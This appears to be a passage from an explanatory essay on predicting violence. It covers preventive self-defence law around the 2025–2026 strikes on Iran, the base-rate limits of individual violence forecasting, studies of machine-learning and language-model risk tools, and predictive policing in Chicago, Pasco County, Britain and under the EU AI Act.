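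O'Meara reports that scholars and states have almost all rejected preventive self-defence, and that the United States itself appeared to return to an imminence requirement in 2016. Some governments have instead loosened the meaning of "imminence". Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed in 2012 that imminence should depend on all the relevant circumstances, including how immediate and how probable the attack is, whether it belongs to a continuing pattern, how much harm it would do, and whether the defender will have a later chance to stop it with less damage to others.

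O'Meara calls this approach contextual imminence and argues that it is the requirement of necessity under another name. He doubts that it is yet the accepted law. He thinks it would still restrain states, because a government would have to identify a particular future attack and show that force was the only reasonable way to stop it. The possibility that a hostile state will one day build a weapon would not be enough. Bethlehem, however, would let a state act without specific evidence of where the attack will happen or exactly what form it will take. A government that knows neither will struggle to identify a particular attack, so the limit O'Meara relies on may be weak.

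In a 1997 ruling on a dam project, the International Court of Justice came close to judging imminence by certainty instead of time. Hungary had abandoned the joint project on the Danube because it feared environmental damage, and the court said that even a distant peril could be "imminent" once its arrival was certain and inevitable. Vergara's distinction between preemption and prevention also depends on certainty. Lubell is wary of applying the ruling to self-defence, because scientists could assess the environmental threat, while a government that fears an attack has to guess at other people's political and military intentions.

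### The people whom a preventive war kills

*Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* (McMahan, 2006) raises an objection that even a certain forecast would not answer. Soldiers who fight in an unjust attack make themselves liable to be killed. But when a state strikes long before the attack it fears, many of the soldiers it kills are asleep in their barracks and know nothing of any plan. Some would refuse to take part, and others would have left the army by the time the war began. They have done even less than the angry man had done by Monday evening, since he had threatened somebody.

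The objection does not cover everyone. On McMahan's account of liability, leaders who have decided on an unjust war may be liable before they give any orders. But a state can seldom attack only the leaders. It could claim that the other deaths are the lesser evil, but this is harder to show when the predicted attack is less likely. It also depends greatly on the size of the operation. The raid on Osirak killed eleven people, whereas the invasion of Iraq led to well over a hundred thousand deaths.

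### Israel's strikes on Iran in June 2025

On 13 June 2025, Israel attacked Iran with about 200 aircraft and with drones launched from secret bases inside the country. It bombed nuclear sites, missile stores and airfields, and killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists. The United States joined in later that month by bombing nuclear facilities. The Israeli army called the operation preemptive, saying that Iran was closer than ever to a nuclear weapon and had repeatedly declared its intent to destroy Israel. According to press reports, Israeli intelligence also believed that Iran was about to test the assembly of a weapon under cover of talks with the United States.

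Middle East Eye reported that the legal scholar Marko Milanovic called Israel's attack on Iran "almost certainly illegal" because nobody had shown that an Iranian attack was imminent. The main reply was that Israel had reached its last window of opportunity to act. Michael Schmitt, an American specialist in the law of war, had proposed this "last window" test more than twenty years earlier. It permits force when the aggressor has irrevocably committed to attacking and the victim must act at once to defend itself meaningfully. In 2022 Schmitt used the test to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine, since Ukraine had not decided to attack Russia. He added that the enemy must also be able to attack.

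In *The “Last Window of Opportunity” Test Is Not the Law* (Opinio Juris, 2025), Kevin Jon Heller objects that Schmitt relaxed the capability requirement for Iran. No government claimed that Iran could already attack Israel with nuclear weapons, so Schmitt extended capability to cover weapons that a state is likely to acquire in the near term. Heller asks whether "near term" means a week or a year, and how likely the acquisition must be. He also asks whether a state with weak bombs may strike earlier than the United States, which can destroy deeply buried sites. Under the test it presumably may, because the weaker state loses its chance to strike effectively sooner. Heller counts only four states that accept the test (the United States, Britain, Australia and probably Israel), against the 120 in the Non-Aligned Movement that reject it.

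His questions about capability are a problem for Israel's case, but the condition of commitment is a bigger one. Völkerrechtsblog points out that this condition required Iran's leaders to be committed to using a nuclear weapon once they had one, and that nobody produced concrete evidence of this. Public threats are some evidence, but governments make many threats they do not carry out. The available intelligence did not even agree that Iran was pursuing a weapon. In March 2025 the American Director of National Intelligence testified that Iran was not, as Brincat and Naranjo Cáceres (2026) note in *Neither preemptive nor legal*.

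Some lawyers defended the strikes without relying on a forecast. Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* concedes that preventive self-defence is unlawful, but argues that Israel and Iran were already at war. Iran had fired hundreds of missiles and drones at Israel in April and October 2024, and armed groups it supported were still attacking. On this view, Israel was escalating a conflict in which it already had a right to defend itself, so it could respond to a growing danger before it became imminent. The response would still have to be necessary and proportionate.

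Milanovic answered that occasional rockets from Iran's allies could hardly make it necessary or proportionate to bomb nuclear facilities and kill the military leadership. The timing also raises a problem for the argument. Just Security acknowledges that Israel's earlier raids had crippled Iran's air defences, creating an opportunity that would last only until Iran repaired them. Such an opportunity shows when an attack would be easiest, and it would be just as attractive to a state with no defensive purpose.

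Another defence is that the missile attacks of 2024 were the armed attack that Article 51 requires. Lawfare's *Rethinking Immediacy in Israel’s Right of Self-Defense* argues that months of delay did not end Israel's right to respond. Lawfare's *Rebutting the Case for Israel’s June 2025 Strikes as Lawful Self-Defense* replies that a state able to wait for months must explain why force was still necessary. Israel would then have to show that further attacks were coming, which again requires a forecast.

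### The war of 2026

On 28 February 2026, Israel and the United States attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Two days earlier, Iran and the United States had ended a round of talks with an agreement to continue. Israel called the strikes "preventive", according to Brincat and Naranjo Cáceres, while the Mail & Guardian's *Khamenei killing puts limits of self-defence under UN Charter to the test* (2026) reported that Israeli and American officials described them as pre-emptive. In the first days of the war, the Mail & Guardian reported that at least 115 children had been killed at a girls' school in the city of Minab, and those children could not have been liable for anything Iran's leaders were planning.

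The American government defended the war without the broad reading of imminence it had sought in 2002. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) reproduces a memorandum of 21 April by Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's Legal Adviser, who wrote that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence". He argued that the attack on Iran was the latest round of a conflict that had never ended, so there was no need to ask again whether an Iranian attack was imminent.

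Critics disputed the premise that the conflict was still going on. Just Security notes that President Trump had announced the official end of the 2025 war, and that the State Department had listed it among eight wars he had ended. It also argues that Rubinstein confuses the rules for conduct during an armed conflict with the rules for starting one. Capturing a single soldier can create a state of armed conflict, and that cannot free either state from having to justify any later attack. Russia and Ukraine had been fighting since 2014, yet hardly anyone thinks this made the 2022 invasion lawful.

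Rubinstein included a preventive argument in a footnote. He wrote that the last effective opportunity to protect civilians from an Iranian nuclear attack would come before Iran obtained a weapon. The United States had rejected this reasoning when Israel offered it in 1981. The argument depends on two predictions, that Iran would have obtained a nuclear weapon and that it would have used it. The memorandum contains much more evidence of Iran's hostility than of any decision to launch a nuclear attack. Lewis and Zengerle report that a group of legal experts found no evidence of an imminent threat from Iran.

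### What machine forecasts would change

Governments already want software that predicts what their adversaries will do. In July 2021 an American commander, General Glen VanHerck, told reporters that the Pentagon was using AI to predict behaviour days ahead, rather than minutes or hours. Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, expect states to use machine learning to estimate how likely another state's activities, such as moving missile launchers, are to lead to an attack. They cite researchers who used such tools to find changes in the news coverage of authoritarian states before armed conflicts.

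A government could then weigh the damage it would suffer by waiting against the damage it would do by striking when no attack was coming and the damage the enemy would do in retaliation. Deeks and colleagues suspect that political and military leaders rarely make this comparison carefully, although health officials routinely weigh false positives against false negatives. Suppose that a system gives a 10 per cent chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people, and that a strike killing 4,000 would certainly prevent it. Waiting would lead to 10,000 deaths on average, so striking would result in fewer expected deaths, even though there is a 90 per cent chance that no attack was coming. If the strike has only a 50 per cent chance of working, it saves 5,000 lives on average, and it does more harm than good if the expected deaths from retaliation exceed 1,000. A better forecast would improve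 only the estimate of how likely the attack is, and the calculation does not include whether any of the 4,000 were liable.

The forecast may not be very reliable. Deeks and colleagues are unsure whether enough accurate historical data exist to train such a system. Wars between states are rare, governments hide their plans, and many older records are not in electronic form. Once a state strikes because of a forecast, nobody can find out whether the enemy would have attacked. Rival systems could also make each other's forecasts come true. If one state prepares to strike because its software predicts an attack, its neighbour's software will detect the preparations and raise its own estimate of the risk of attack.

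Machine learning also complicates the duty to justify a strike. States must report acts of self-defence to the Security Council, but a government may be unable to explain why its system predicted an attack. Deeks and her colleagues add that a system designed to show the basis for its predictions could make decisions to strike easier to explain than they are now. That would help honest governments more than it would restrain dishonest ones, which could choose what to disclose.

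Grimal and Pollard go much further in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*. They argue that the law should let an AI authorise force against a grave threat that is not imminent, though they admit that the law does not generally allow this now. The obvious obstacle is the requirement that force be a last resort. If an AI in 2021 predicts an attack in 2029, its government has eight years to try something else. Grimal and Pollard propose applying the necessity test to the situation forecast for 2029 rather than the situation in 2021. They compare the AI to a chess engine that has already calculated every move and found that no peaceful option remains. They would also require the AI to account for the aftermath of war, and to act early only where that would do less harm.

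The proposal works only if a machine can rule out every peaceful outcome years ahead. Chess is a poor guide here, because both players can see the whole board, neither can change the rules, and each knows the other's aim. In eight years a government may fall, sign a treaty or lose interest in the war. Grimal and Pollard also expect these systems to be able to manipulate events to shape the future. If they are right, a state could often avoid the attack without force, and force would then not be a last resort. Much of their article concerns propaganda and other attempts to influence an adversary's population, many of which do not count as force. Their argument is more persuasive for early non-violent measures than for early bombing.

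Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, is more cautious. He accepts that AI may help identify incoming attacks, but thinks programmers would find it very difficult to turn necessity and proportionality into code, because both depend so heavily on context. If the law permits force before an attack at all, he would require the attack to be unavoidable and so close that there is no time to try anything else. A long-range forecast could at best meet the first of these conditions, because the earlier it comes, the more time there is to try something else.

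Some objections to early strikes do not depend on doubting the AI's predictions. People who read Article 51 literally rely only on its wording, and McMahan's objection depends on what the people struck have done. Heller's argument, however, assumes that governments will misread one another or lie about what they expect, so an accurate system that outsiders could inspect would weaken it.

It is also possible that AI changes very little in the law. The rules on resorting to force depend on whether a state has suffered or faces an armed attack, not on who or what decided to use force. The definition of an armed attack doesn't require fault or intention, so human or software error doesn't affect whether a strike counts as one. A state that bombs its neighbour because of a false forecast may therefore have carried out an armed attack, which would entitle the neighbour to fight back.

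## How accurately can individual violence be predicted?

Researchers can test forecasts of individual violence much more thoroughly than forecasts of war, because courts, hospitals and police forces keep records on many thousands of people. But serious attacks by individuals are also rare, so even a forecasting method that is seldom wrong about a given person can be wrong about most of the people it flags.

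### Measures of accuracy

A test's sensitivity is the share of future attackers it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless people it leaves unflagged. A test with 99 per cent specificity wrongly flags one of every hundred harmless people it examines, and each person wrongly flagged is called a false positive.

Researchers can calculate both figures only after they know who attacked. An officer deciding whether to restrain a flagged person needs the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who would attack.

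Forecasts that give probabilities should be well calibrated, meaning that among all the people given a 10 per cent chance of attacking, about 10 per cent go on to attack. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. If one resident in 10,000 will attack, a forecaster who gives everybody a 0.01 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated, but the police cannot use those forecasts to decide whom to watch.

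### A city with 100 future attackers

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000,000 people in a city will commit a serious attack within a year. The base rate, which is the share of a population who will in fact do the predicted thing, is 1 in 10,000. A test with 90 per cent sensitivity and 99 per cent specificity would sort the city like this:

| | Will attack | Will not attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
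| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged people are future attackers, so the positive predictive value is about 0.9 per cent. If the police detained everyone on the list, they would hold 111 harmless people for each attacker, and ten attackers would still be free.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer for a population of any size. It divides the share of the population who are flagged attackers by the share who are flagged at all. The first share is the sensitivity multiplied by the base rate. The second also includes the false positives:

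positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

In the city, the flagged attackers are 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.00009 of the population, and the false positives are 0.01 × 0.9999 = 0.009999. The share of flagged people who are attackers is therefore 0.00009 / (0.00009 + 0.009999), or about 0.9 per cent.

Catching the ten attackers the test missed would raise the share of correct flags only to about 1 per cent, because the 9,999 false positives would remain. Specificity matters far more. At 99.99 per cent specificity, the test would wrongly flag about 100 people instead of 9,999, and about 47 per cent of its flags would be correct. For 99 per cent of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about one person in the whole city.

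Threat assessors usually start with somebody who has already alarmed people, which raises the base rate. If they used the first test on 1,000 men of whom 100 will attack, it would flag 90 attackers and nine others, so 91 per cent of the flags would be right. The angry man, who wrote on Monday that he could kill his former partner, belongs to a narrower group of this kind, but nobody knows its exact base rate. The test might also be less accurate in that group. If it did well in the city by picking out people who make angry threats, it will be less useful for distinguishing between men who have all made them.

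The same arithmetic applies to software already on sale. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial filter for harmful messages and found that it wrongly flagged only 1.3 per cent of harmless English texts, even though the testers had deliberately made them hard. But if one message in a hundred were harmful, only 18 to 36 per cent of the filter's flags for bullying, social engineering and money-mule recruitment would be correct. These categories do not include violence, which occurs in fewer than one message in a hundred on most platforms.

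### Machine learning and violence

Most studies of violence prediction report accuracy as a single number, the area under the curve (AUC). It is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who became violent than to a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it does not show how many of the people flagged as dangerous did not become violent.

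The broadest evidence on machine learning comes from *Machine learning for violence prediction* (Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2025), a review of 38 studies of 40 "black box" models, such as neural networks, whose workings people cannot easily follow. The studies covered about 2.4 million people, almost nine in ten of them male. Twenty-six studies concerned criminal violence, including reoffending and violence against partners, and most of the others concerned violence by hospital inpatients.

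The AUCs in the review run from 0.63 to 0.99, but the highest scores are among the least trustworthy. The study with an AUC of 0.99 did not report how many violent people it included or test its model on a second population. Another model scored 0.91, but its developers used 67 variables to predict 26 violent outcomes. With so few outcomes, a model can fit chance patterns in its sample and then predict poorly for new people. Half of the 40 models had fewer than ten outcomes for each variable, although the guidelines recommend at least twenty for methods of this kind.

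Kozhevnikova and colleagues judged 31 of the 38 studies to be at high risk of bias and only three at low risk. Eight studies reported calibration, and three tested a model on people from another place or period. When the one study that took every recommended precaution tested its two models of reoffending in a second place, the AUC of the six-month model fell from 0.85 to 0.69. The reviewers called the models' overall clinical usefulness poor and did not recommend using any current model.

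The models also forecast over much longer periods than the week in the angry man's case. Those for violent reoffending covered almost four years on average, and those for inpatient violence about 45 weeks. A score for the next four years may help a probation officer decide whom to see more often, but no one can use it to predict that a man will attack on Saturday. The reviewers recommend updating scores frequently, because some events raise the risk of violence mainly in the following week. Learning about a former partner's new relationship might be such an event.

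Kozhevnikova and colleagues note that black-box models are unlikely to predict better than simple statistical formulas from ordinary records. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026), for example, summarises earlier research on COMPAS, a commercial tool for estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. That research found that COMPAS was right about 65 per cent of the time, no better than people with little or no expertise, and that a formula with two variables did as well. These results cover reoffending of every kind, which is much more common than serious violence.

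### Patients leaving secure hospitals

Psychiatrists have more experience of predicting violence than most people, and they often use structured questionnaires. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, reviewed 50 studies of patients discharged from secure hospitals. For the tools with enough good tests, the average AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.72. Nine studies reported the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who reoffended violently. It ranged from 30 to 74 per cent, so at least a quarter of the flagged patients in each study did not reoffend violently. These values are far higher than 0.9 per cent, but the patients were much more likely to be violent than the residents of a city, and some studies followed them for many years.

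In a newer test, a tool's sensitivity and specificity depended heavily on the threshold for flagging a patient. *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health* (Sivak, Forsman and colleagues, 2026) tested a Swedish tool called FoVOx on 767 patients discharged between 2014 and 2023. Its AUC was 0.69 over one year and 0.71 over two. When staff flag everyone with a predicted one-year risk of at least 5 per cent, the tool has 70 per cent sensitivity and 57 per cent specificity. At a threshold of 20 per cent, sensitivity falls to 2 per cent and specificity rises to 99 per cent.

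Roughly 4 per cent of discharged patients reoffend violently each year, or 40 in 1,000. The lower threshold would flag 28 of those 40 along with about 413 patients who would not reoffend, while the higher threshold would flag about one of the 40 along with about ten who would not. Sivak and colleagues explain that much of the violence came from patients with low scores, because there were so many of them. Detaining only the patients with the highest scores would therefore have prevented very little of it.

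Sivak and colleagues also built an updated version that accounts for personality disorders and treatment with the drug clozapine. It scored 0.77, but on the same patients they used to build it. The original FoVOx had also scored 0.77 on its first sample, so the new version may also be less accurate on new patients.

### Violence between partners

The research closest to the angry man's case concerns domestic abuse. Thornton (2017), in *Police Attempts to Predict Domestic Murder and Serious Assaults*, examined all 118 domestic killings, attempted murders and most serious assaults in the Thames Valley, in southern England, from 2007 to 2009. In 55 per cent of the cases, the police had no record of earlier contact with the victim. They had rated only six of the other 53 cases as high risk, and none of those six was a murder.

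Over the same three years, officers gave 2,721 high-risk ratings in cases where no deadly violence followed. As a forecast of deadly violence, a high-risk rating would have had a positive predictive value of about 0.2 per cent. That comparison is a little unfair to the police, because they also use the rating for other serious harm. A high rating also leads several agencies to agree on a plan to protect the victim, and those plans may have prevented some attacks.

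Officers did poorly even at predicting less extreme harm. *Dashing Hopes?* (Turner, Medina and Brown, 2019) studied a large British police force whose officers ask victims 27 questions and then rate the risk. Among about 41,600 incidents between partners or former partners, 5.6 per cent of the victims suffered serious harm again within a year. The study found the officers' ratings "little better than random". A statistical model using the same answers did only modestly better. The answers themselves may be part of the problem, because officers collect them from frightened people soon after an emergency call.

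An AI that can read the man's messages has information that these officers lacked. It might see the threat to a friend on Monday and the gun purchase on Thursday. It would also see threats from many men who never buy a gun, and gun purchases by people with no grudge. Experiments are needed to find out whether the extra information is enough to predict violence accurately.

### Tests of language models

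No published test appears to compare a current large language model's forecasts of violence with who later became violent. The closest experiments use older models, invented cases or outcomes other than violence.

The 2025 review includes a study that used BERT, an earlier type of language model that Google published in 2019, to predict real violence by hospital patients from clinical notes. The model's AUC was 0.78, about as good as the better questionnaires, but nobody had tested it at another hospital.

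Farber (2025), in *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, gave ten invented cases to three criminologists and to the September 2024 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. On a scale from 1 to 5, the chatbots rated the risk at 3.4 on average, and the criminologists rated it at 2.8. The chatbots agreed with one another more closely than the criminologists did, but gave more weight to a person's history and less to recent improvement. Because the offenders were invented, nobody can say which group was right. The chatbots' agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because systems trained on similar texts may make the same mistakes.

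In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026) recruited 180 people who had been through partner violence, suicidality or substance misuse, and turned their survey answers into short case descriptions. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet usually identified the kind of danger, and their judgements of its severity largely matched the participants' own. The study did not test prediction, and knowing whether a particular person will soon hurt someone is harder than recognising past danger.

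Results on reoffending in general are mixed. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) used language models to analyse around 100,000 written exchanges from each of two therapeutic communities, one for men and one for women. Their forecasts had an AUC of 0.70 to 0.72, about 30 per cent higher than forecasts based on what was known at entry. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), a model's predictions added nothing useful to the ordinary case data. The results may differ because the first experiment gave the models a large body of new text, while the second mostly relied on their general knowledge.

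Future tests will need to report false positives separately, because models with the same overall score can differ greatly in how many they produce. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) asked language models to search artificial office records for employees who threatened their company's security. Two models scored 0.80 on F1, a common measure that combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, but one wrongly flagged 2.1 per cent of the normal behaviour and the other 81.3 per cent. The first reported three people for investigation and the second reported forty-one.

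### Forecasts of public events

An AI that forecasts elections or ceasefires well may still be poor at forecasting one person's violence. Journalists and pollsters publish a great deal about an election, and the result is public, but much of what determines whether a man attacks his former partner is private. Access to his messages would remove only part of this difficulty, because he may not have decided whether to attack when the AI makes its forecast.

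Public questions also tend to have uncertain answers, so a forecaster gains a lot by telling a 30 per cent chance from a 70 per cent one. With rare violence, the forecaster must pick out the few people whose risk is far above 1 in 10,000. Ordinary scoring methods give little credit for this. The Brier score, a common method, is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so a perfect score is zero. A forecaster who predicted no attacks in the city of a million would get a nearly perfect score of 0.0001 but miss all 100 attackers.

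It is also harder to train an AI to predict individual violence, because serious attackers are rare. At the city's base rate, researchers would need a year of private data on ten million people to collect a thousand examples. Training the AI on more elections could not make up for a shortage of these examples.

### What nobody sees after restraint

Suppose the police detain the angry man on Wednesday because of the forecast and release him the following week. On Saturday nothing happens at the woman's house. The records look the same whether he would have driven there with a gun or stayed at home.

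A court that detains a defendant before trial never learns whether he would have turned up if released. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this the problem of selective labels in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*. Each person has one possible outcome for each action others might take, and only one of those outcomes happens.

Restraining someone may prevent the attack that was forecast, which makes the forecast's accuracy hard to measure. Police could count every detention that isn't followed by an attack as a success, but then no forecast that led to detention could ever be counted as wrong. Counting each one as a false positive instead would make an excellent system look useless.

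The same gap affects the hospital studies. Swedish courts decide when to discharge patients partly based on their risk, so Sivak and colleagues could test FoVOx only on people whom a court had thought safe enough to release. Nobody knows how well the tool would rank the patients who stayed in hospital. Most studies also count convictions or charges instead of violence. If a man with a low score beats his wife and nobody reports it, these studies count his score as a correct forecast.

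Acting on forecasts changes the data used to train the next system, because the attacks that police prevent never appear in the records. Suppose that 1,000 men threaten a former partner, and that 100 of them would attack if nobody intervened. The police respond to every threat and prevent 80 of the attacks. The new records show only 20 attacks, so a model trained on them estimates a threatening man's chance of attacking at 2 per cent instead of 10. If the police respond less because the scores are low, the attacks will return.

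Predictions can also overstate risk. Raji and colleagues warn of "zombie predictions", which are too high because they rely on records from before services improved. Police attention can inflate predictions too. A force that watches the people on a list of likely offenders, as Chicago's did, may arrest them for crimes it would have missed if others had committed them. A model trained on those arrests will then give the people on the list higher scores.

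### Study designs that help

The cleanest test would be to record every forecast, tell nobody and see who attacks. Researchers can do this with old records, or with forecasts so weak that nobody would act on them. Few people would accept withholding a forecast that a woman's former partner had a 99 per cent chance of killing her.

Researchers can instead choose at random which cases come with a forecast. Raji and colleagues think this may be the ideal design, and cite an experiment of this kind with a risk score for defendants awaiting trial. If judges see the score in half of the cases, researchers can compare the two halves to see whether the score changes judges' decisions and whether fewer people come to harm. Such an experiment measures the benefit of the forecast, which a police chief most needs to know, but it does not show what any particular detained person would have done.

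Some studies estimate the effect of restraint by comparing people just above and just below a threshold. If officials restrain everyone who scores 20 or more, people who score 19 and 21 are nearly alike except for the restraint, so any large difference in their later behaviour is probably due to it. This comparison works only near the threshold and shows little about someone who scores 90.

Other researchers use differences between judges. Where courts assign cases roughly at random, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, so the behaviour of the extra people whom lenient judges release suggests what similar people detained by strict judges would have done. But if every judge detains the most alarming defendants, this method can't show what those defendants would have done, and a claim of 99 per cent accuracy would mostly be about people like them.

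Raji and colleagues also distinguish a person's risk from the benefit of intervening. The man with the highest risk may not be the one an intervention would change most. A forecaster could therefore estimate his chance of attacking under each possible response, instead of only his chance if nobody acts. Those estimates would help show whether detention passes the necessity test.

Measures milder than detention also leave more evidence of whether the forecast was right. If the woman spends Saturday at her sister's and the man arrives at her empty house with a loaded gun, the forecast was probably right. If he stays at home, the police learn less, because he may have heard that she had gone.

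## What happened when police acted on predictions about people?

In the 2010s, two American police forces listed people who seemed likely to be involved in future crimes and sent officers to visit them. The officers did not need evidence that anyone on the list was planning an attack. Both forces later abandoned their lists. Britain has since studied similar forecasts for people on probation, and the European Union has banned some forecasts of this kind.

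### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In March 2013 the Chicago Police Department sent its district commanders the names of 426 people it considered at especially high risk of involvement in gun violence. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology had built the model behind this Strategic Subject List. The first version predicted who would be murdered, rather than who would shoot somebody. In *Predictions put into practice*, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated that version for RAND, an American research institute.

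The model had two inputs, both taken from arrest records. The first was how many of the people arrested with the subject were later murdered. The second was how many murder victims had been arrested with one of the subject's fellow arrestees. Recent links counted for more than old ones. The score expressed the subject's risk as a multiple of the general public's. The researchers capped it at 500 because the formula gave some people implausibly high scores.

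Each of the 22 districts was to receive the names of its 20 highest scorers and anyone else whose score had reached the cap. Headquarters then altered the list using its own intelligence. Almost all the people on it were men, and those listed averaged about 19 prior arrests.

Headquarters told the commanders very little about what to do next. In seven districts, officers went looking for the listed people at home or elsewhere. In ten, officers approached them if they happened to notice them, and the other five districts did some of both. RAND's researchers watched the meetings at which commanders reported to their superiors, and the commanders did not mention the list in more than two thirds of their presentations. The list forecast who would be murdered, yet the advice senior officers did give included finding ways to detain listed people for longer, instead of arresting them for minor offences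 and releasing them straight away.

The police would not let Saunders and colleagues choose at random who went on the list, so the researchers built a comparison group from 17,754 people with an arrest record and at least one link to a murder victim. Some of these people had scores as high as people on the list, because headquarters had left out some high scorers and quieter districts had filled their quotas with lower scorers. The researchers gave the most weight to people who resembled the listed group in age, race, arrests and score. This weighting made the comparison about as informative as one with 273 people. The researchers could not account for whatever intelligence headquarters had used to choose names.

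Over the following year, being on the list made no detectable difference to a person's chance of being the victim of a shooting or murder. Murders in the city fell after the list was introduced, but Saunders and colleagues found that the fall had begun months earlier. People on the list were 39 per cent more likely than the matched comparison group to have recorded contact with police, and 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The arrest figure is based on nine arrests among people on the list and five in the comparison group, so a few cases could have changed it a lot.

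The additional contact did not explain the additional arrests. The police department told the researchers that when a shooting happened, officers looked through the list for suspects. This may have helped them solve more shootings, or it may have led them to suspect listed people too readily. The figures cover arrests rather than convictions, so they don't show which. In either case, officers treated a forecast that a man would be shot as a reason to suspect that he had shot someone.

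Three of the 426 people on the list were murdered within the year. That rate, 0.7 per cent, was more than 200 times the rate for Chicagoans without a criminal record, but 402 of the city's 405 murder victims were not on the list. The developers later reported that 29 per cent of the top 400 people in a newer version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That is much better, although "involved" seems to include people who were shot.

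Chicago stopped using the scores in November 2019. Two months later the city's inspector general reported that they were unreliable, and that an arrest could count against someone even if it did not lead to a conviction.

### Pasco County

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, had a much clearer plan for its deputies. It used a simple algorithm to list "prolific offenders", many of them under 18, and sent deputies to their homes. Smith Forensic (2024) cites a Tampa Bay Times count of more than 12,500 such visits. The programme began in 2011, according to Southern Legal Counsel, a Florida law firm that later sued the office for its records.

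The office also kept a list of schoolchildren. Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff’s Office Agrees To End ‘Predictive Policing’ Program That Targeted Students* reports that one D in a semester was enough to mark a pupil as "at risk", and so were three or four absences in a quarter. Being the victim of a crime also counted.

On their visits, deputies looked for violations they could ticket, such as long grass, missing house numbers, unvaccinated pets and tinted car windows, according to Wilson (2024) in *Case Closed*. Wilson writes for the Institute for Justice, the law firm that represented residents against the sheriff, but much of his evidence comes from the office's own files. In one email, a deputy wrote that the goal was to get people "to move away or go to prison". Another deputy, in his annual review, listed his main achievement as helping to get people evicted from thirteen addresses.

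Robert Jones, one of the residents who sued, told FOX 13 that deputies came to his house hundreds of times in a year (*Pasco Sheriff’s Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*). They had listed his son after the boy got into a fight and had to change schools. They arrested the son 16 times and Jones six times, once for overgrown grass.

Jones and three others sued in 2021, and the sheriff's office settled in December 2024, just before the trial. In Wilson's account of the agreement, the office accepted that its checks had violated the Constitution in three ways: deputies had gone beyond knocking on the front door, which any caller may do; they had interfered with family relationships; and they had interfered with residents' liberty without due process. The office paid $105,000 and promised never to bring the programme back.

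The sheriff's office told FOX 13 that the settlement was "strictly a financial decision" and concerned only four people. It added that a court had found its written policies constitutional. The office may be right about its policies even if deputies broke the law in carrying them out. The settlement does not bind other police forces because it is not a court ruling.

None of the three violations depended on whether the forecasts were accurate. Wilson describes a video in which deputies go behind a man's house late at night, knock on his window and tell him to come out so they can give him a citation. The deputies would have had no right to be there even if the algorithm had been right about everyone on the list.

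In 2022 a spokeswoman defended the programme as a way to connect past offenders with help, according to Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit* (2024). Evicting a family seems unlikely to do that. She also said the programme had reduced crime, but crime fell in much of the United States during the 2010s, so a fall in one county is weak evidence that the visits worked.

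### Britain's homicide prediction research

In April 2025, the civil liberties group Statewatch published documents about a British government project to predict who would kill. *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system* reported that Greater Manchester Police had shared data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including victims, witnesses and missing people as well as suspects. The data included markers for mental illness, addiction, self-harm and disability, which the ministry expected to be good predictors.

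The Ministry of Justice had described a narrower project in its *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2023). Officials wrote that they had obtained police data only on people who already had a conviction and a full risk assessment by the probation service. They said the work was research and would not affect any individual's case, and they had no plans to give the predictions to the police.

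The two accounts partly overlap, because a convicted person may also appear in police files as a victim or witness. They differ more over what would happen next. Euronews (2025) reported that the ministry, in its data protection assessment, promised a final report with thoughts on putting the work into operation.

*Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025) appears to be that report. It came out in December 2025 and covered 274,811 people in England and Wales with at least one conviction. The researchers combined records from prisons, probation, the national police computer and two local forces, and tested several kinds of model. About 4.5 per cent of the men and 1.9 per cent of the women later committed serious violence.

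Local police data had been one of the main reasons for the project, but Setchi and colleagues found no evidence that these data significantly improved the ministry's predictions. However, they had the data for fewer than one person in eleven and could not test many of their ideas. Incidents in prison and better summaries of criminal history were more promising. The researchers also warn that nobody can predict such an offence with high certainty, only that the risk is higher for some offenders than for others.

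So the ministry has not built a system that searches the general public for potential murderers, although some headlines suggested it had. Probation officers already use statistical risk scores, and this research could improve them. But Statewatch was right to doubt that the work would remain research. Setchi and colleagues recommend using the new methods in the next generation of probation scores. They also encourage police forces to develop their own predictors for people with at least one conviction, if the data are credible and there are safeguards against bias.

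### The European ban

The EU's AI Act regulates the prediction itself, regardless of what police do with it. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) has prohibited using AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment is based solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their behaviour. The Act's preamble links the ban to the presumption of innocence and states that nobody should be judged on predictions based only on characteristics such as nationality, place of birth, number of children, debts or type of car.

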